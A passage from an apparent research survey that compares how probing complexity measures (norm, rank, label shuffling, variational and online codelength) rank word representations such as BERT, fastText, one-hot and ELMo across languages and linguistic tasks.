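| Task and language | Norm and rank | Norm and shuffled | Rank and shuffled |
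|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech, Basque | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Parts of speech, English | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Parts of speech, Finnish | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Parts of speech, Marathi | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Parts of speech, Turkish | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Arc labels, Basque | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Arc labels, English | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Arc labels, Finnish | 0.83 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
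| Arc labels, Marathi | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Arc labels, Turkish | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

On parts of speech, τ averages 0.83 between norm and rank, but 0.47 between norm and label shuffling and 0.53 between rank and label shuffling. Norm and rank both describe the weight matrix of a linear probe, whereas the label-shuffling sweep used networks with up to five hidden layers. The lower values therefore reflect a change in the probe as well as the measure.

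The results for English, the language with the most representations, overstate how well the measures agree on whether BERT or fastText wins. BERT wins under all three measures in English, and fastText wins under all three in Turkish, but the measures disagree in the other languages. In Basque, fastText wins under the norm and BERT wins under the other two. In Finnish, fastText wins under the norm, BERT wins under rank, and they tie under label shuffling. In Marathi, BERT wins under the norm and rank, but fastText wins under label shuffling, by 0.57 to 0.50.

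The measures agree more on arc labelling, with averages of 0.95, 0.72 and 0.75. fastText never ranks above BERT on this task, in any language or by any measure, though the two tie twice. Wider gaps are harder to reverse, and under a rank limit BERT leads by 0.04 to 0.15 on arc labels, whereas the two are never more than 0.04 apart on parts of speech. One-hot and random are the only pair that any two measures rank in opposite orders on arc labels.

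It is less clear whether the measures leave the same representations off the pooled frontier. Under the norm, fastText and one-hot vectors together dominate BERT on parts of speech in Basque, Finnish and Turkish. Under a rank limit, BERT has the largest hypervolume in Basque and Finnish, so no other representation can dominate it alone in those languages. The hypervolumes can't rule out that two others dominate it together, each doing better over a different range of ranks.

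The two memorisation measures are nearly interchangeable. On both labelling tasks, shuffling the words as well as the labels changed each contextual representation's hypervolume by at most 0.02.

Immer and colleagues provide an outside check because they rank representations by Bayesian evidence, which uses none of these complexity measures. In Turkish, evidence also put fastText ahead of BERT on parts of speech, and it put BERT ahead on arc labels in every language they tested. They see an advantage in that their ranking, unlike a hypervolume, does not depend on a complexity metric. The results for Basque, Finnish and Marathi show that the hypervolume's dependence on the metric matters in practice, although evidence depends on the priors and architectures in the set of probes.

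These two papers use "random" for different representations, which can make them seem to disagree when they don't. Immer and colleagues draw a new random vector for every token, so the vectors carry no information. Pimentel and colleagues give each word type one fixed random vector, a representation that Immer and colleagues call word identity.

### One-hot against random vectors

One-hot vectors do better than random ones under the norm and rank measures, on both labelling tasks in all five languages. Under label shuffling, random vectors match one-hot vectors on parts of speech in English and do better by 0.03 to 0.07 in the other four languages. Random vectors also do better on arc labels in Basque, Marathi and Turkish, and on dependency parsing in all five languages.

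Training must somehow cause this, since it is the only difference between the two kinds of vector in *Pareto Probing*. But it affects the three measures differently.

Under a rank limit, training the word vectors gives a linear probe no unfair advantage over using true one-hot vectors. Let E be the matrix whose columns are the trained vectors for all V word types. A linear probe W computes its scores from the product WE, which has one row per label and one column per word type. If W has rank at most r, so does WE. Conversely, if the vectors have at least r coordinates, every matrix of that size with rank at most r can be written as such a product. On words from the training data, the probe can therefore compute exactly the same functions as a probe with the same rank limit on true one-hot vectors.

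The nuclear norm is easier to distort, because the vectors can grow while the weights of W shrink.

Label shuffling puts the one-hot vectors at a disadvantage because training fits them to the shuffled labels, which moves their probes to the right on the plot. In Basque, for example, a curve that stayed flat at the dictionary lookup's 86% accuracy would have to start at a shuffled accuracy of about 0.34 to produce the one-hot hypervolume of 0.57. A small network on fixed random vectors has far fewer weights for memorising labels, so its points can start further left.

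The reversal probably isn't just a result of how the paper built its one-hot vectors. A linear probe on true one-hot vectors has a separate column of weights for each word type, so it could also give every word its most common shuffled label. True one-hot vectors would therefore probably look complex under label shuffling too. The two measures can disagree because rank counts the directions in that table of weights, while label shuffling measures how much the table can store.

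### Two codes, seven tasks

Voita and Titov describe their variational and online codes as two estimates of the same quantity and report that the two agree. Their comparison of trained ELMo with a version with random weights above layer 0 lets us check this on seven tasks. The last column gives τ between the two codes across five representations: layer 0, the two trained layers and the two random ones.

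| Task | Variational code, layers 1 / 2 (kbits) | Online code, layers 1 / 2 (kbits) | τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 209 / 252 | 192 / 216 | 0.90 |
| Phrase types | 603 / 719 | 570 / 680 | 1.00 |
| Dependency arcs | 80 / 94 | 74 / 82 | 0.90 |
| Named entities | 27 / 30 | 27 / 26 | 0.70 |
| Semantic roles (who did what to whom) | 228 / 272 | 212 / 245 | 0.90 |
| Coreference (do two phrases refer to the same thing?) | 50.3 / 56.8 | 51 / 55 | 0.10 |
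| Relations between two nouns | 8.0 / 8.4 | 8.8 / 8.6 | 0.70 |

A value of 0.90 comes from a tie between the two random layers, not from the codes ranking any pair in opposite orders. The codes therefore agree fully on four of the seven tasks.

Only the variational code supports the paper's statement that layer 2 is worse than layer 1 on every task. The online code is slightly shorter on layer 2 for entities and relations, which are also the only tasks where layer 2 has higher accuracy (95.3% against 95.0% for entities, and 77.0% against 75.2% for relations). The differences in online code length are tiny. For entities, the code compresses the labels 19.9 times on layer 2 and 19.8 times on layer 1, a difference that another random seed might reverse.

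The measures disagree more seriously on coreference. On layer 2, the variational code is 56.8 kbits for trained ELMo and 54.3 kbits for the random version, so coreference appears easier to extract from random weights. The online code gives the expected order, with 55 kbits for the trained model and 65 kbits for the random one.

The variational training seems to have gone wrong here, judging by the accuracies. On trained layer 2, the standard probe was 92.2% accurate, but the variational probe reached only 90.3%. On the random version, both kinds of probe were about 90.4% accurate. With the variational method, the trained network therefore had no advantage in accuracy, even before codelengths were compared.

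This method seems to hurt layer 2 more in general. On all seven tasks, switching from the standard probe to the variational one lowered accuracy at least as much on layer 2 as on layer 1, within rounding. On relations, the loss was 5.4 points on layer 2 and 4.1 on layer 1. The variational bound depends strongly on the choice of prior and approximating family, according to *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025). A poor choice of either could lengthen the code more for one layer than for another.

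On coreference, the online code is shorter for layer 0 (60 kbits) than for the random contextual layers (65 kbits), but layer 0 ranks last by both variational code length and accuracy.

### Four sources of disagreement

Many of the reversals involve gaps too small to interpret. If we treat hypervolumes within 0.02 of each other as equal, an arbitrary but modest allowance, BERT and fastText tie under all three measures in Basque. In Finnish and Turkish, fastText leads under the norm and ties with BERT under the other two measures. A reversal remains only in Marathi, where BERT leads by 0.04 under rank and fastText leads by 0.07 under label shuffling. Repeating the sweeps with new seeds would show which of the small gaps are real.

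The norm of a probe depends on the scale of the vectors, which seems to affect RoBERTa's results. On English arc labels, RoBERTa trails BERT by 0.08 under the nuclear norm, but the two tie under both rank and label shuffling. On parts of speech, RoBERTa trails by 0.04 under the norm but leads by 0.01 under rank. This pattern would arise if the useful directions in RoBERTa's vectors had less variance than those in BERT's, because probes would then need larger weights to produce the same scores. Whitening both sets of vectors and repeating the norm sweep would test this explanation.

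Vector length can also affect the ranking. *Does My Representation Capture X?* (2021), which presents a software tool for probing, recommends comparing representations of the same size where possible. Shorter vectors may reach their highest accuracy with simpler probes and so look better than they are. For example, standard fastText vectors have 300 coordinates, while BERT-base vectors have 768.

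Some measures disagree because they measure different things, and more data or better training would not reconcile them. Control accuracy partly measures how easily a probe can identify words, as Li and colleagues found when they probed GPT-2 with prompts. Label-shuffled complexity partly measures how many distinct vectors the representation supplies. On Marathi parts of speech, label-shuffled complexity ranks BERT (0.50) below even random vectors (0.52), probably because the Marathi treebank is small. Under the norm, BERT leads random vectors by 0.18.

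Pimentel and colleagues warned that the choice of measure affects how much linguistic structure a researcher finds. They asked anyone who proposes a new measure to state whether it describes a family of probes or a single trained probe, and whether it describes capacity or bias.

**Crossing curves.** Even with perfect data, two summaries of the same curves can disagree if the curves cross, because the summaries weight parts of the axis differently. Under the norm, for example, the curves for BERT and one-hot vectors cross on Basque parts of speech, and BERT's hypervolume is only 0.01 larger with a cap of 400. If BERT led by two points over the last half of the axis, lowering the cap to 200 would erase its advantage. Codelength has the same weakness because learning curves can also cross, so the winner can change with the size of the training set. To test whether crossing curves explain a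 disagreement, one can vary only the cap or the training-set size.

### Later comparisons

Few studies since 2020 have set out to compare the measures themselves. In *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020), Zhu and Rudzicz compared two criteria for choosing a probe, selectivity and the information gain that Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues computed with control functions. They showed that the two estimates have errors of very similar form when both are measured in cross-entropy, so they expected both measures to favour the same probes.

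Zhu and Rudzicz's experiments support this less than the theory suggests. They used Spearman's correlation, which compares positions in two rankings and is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation between selectivity, measured in accuracy, and information gain, measured in cross-entropy, was 0.16 in English, 0.09 in French and 0.14 in Spanish. They point out that switching a single criterion from accuracy to cross-entropy gave similar values, from 0.06 to 0.18. The two criteria therefore differ no more than one criterion measured in two units, but the choice of unit alone can reorder the probes almost completely.

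Li, Bornschein and Hutter found that rankings of image networks by accuracy were inconsistent across different kinds of probe. This is one reason they recommend codelength with switching between probes as a single score.

No study seems to have measured norm, rank, memorisation and codelength on the same set of trained probes, so it is hard to tell how often the measures would disagree if the probes, data and vector scaling were the same.
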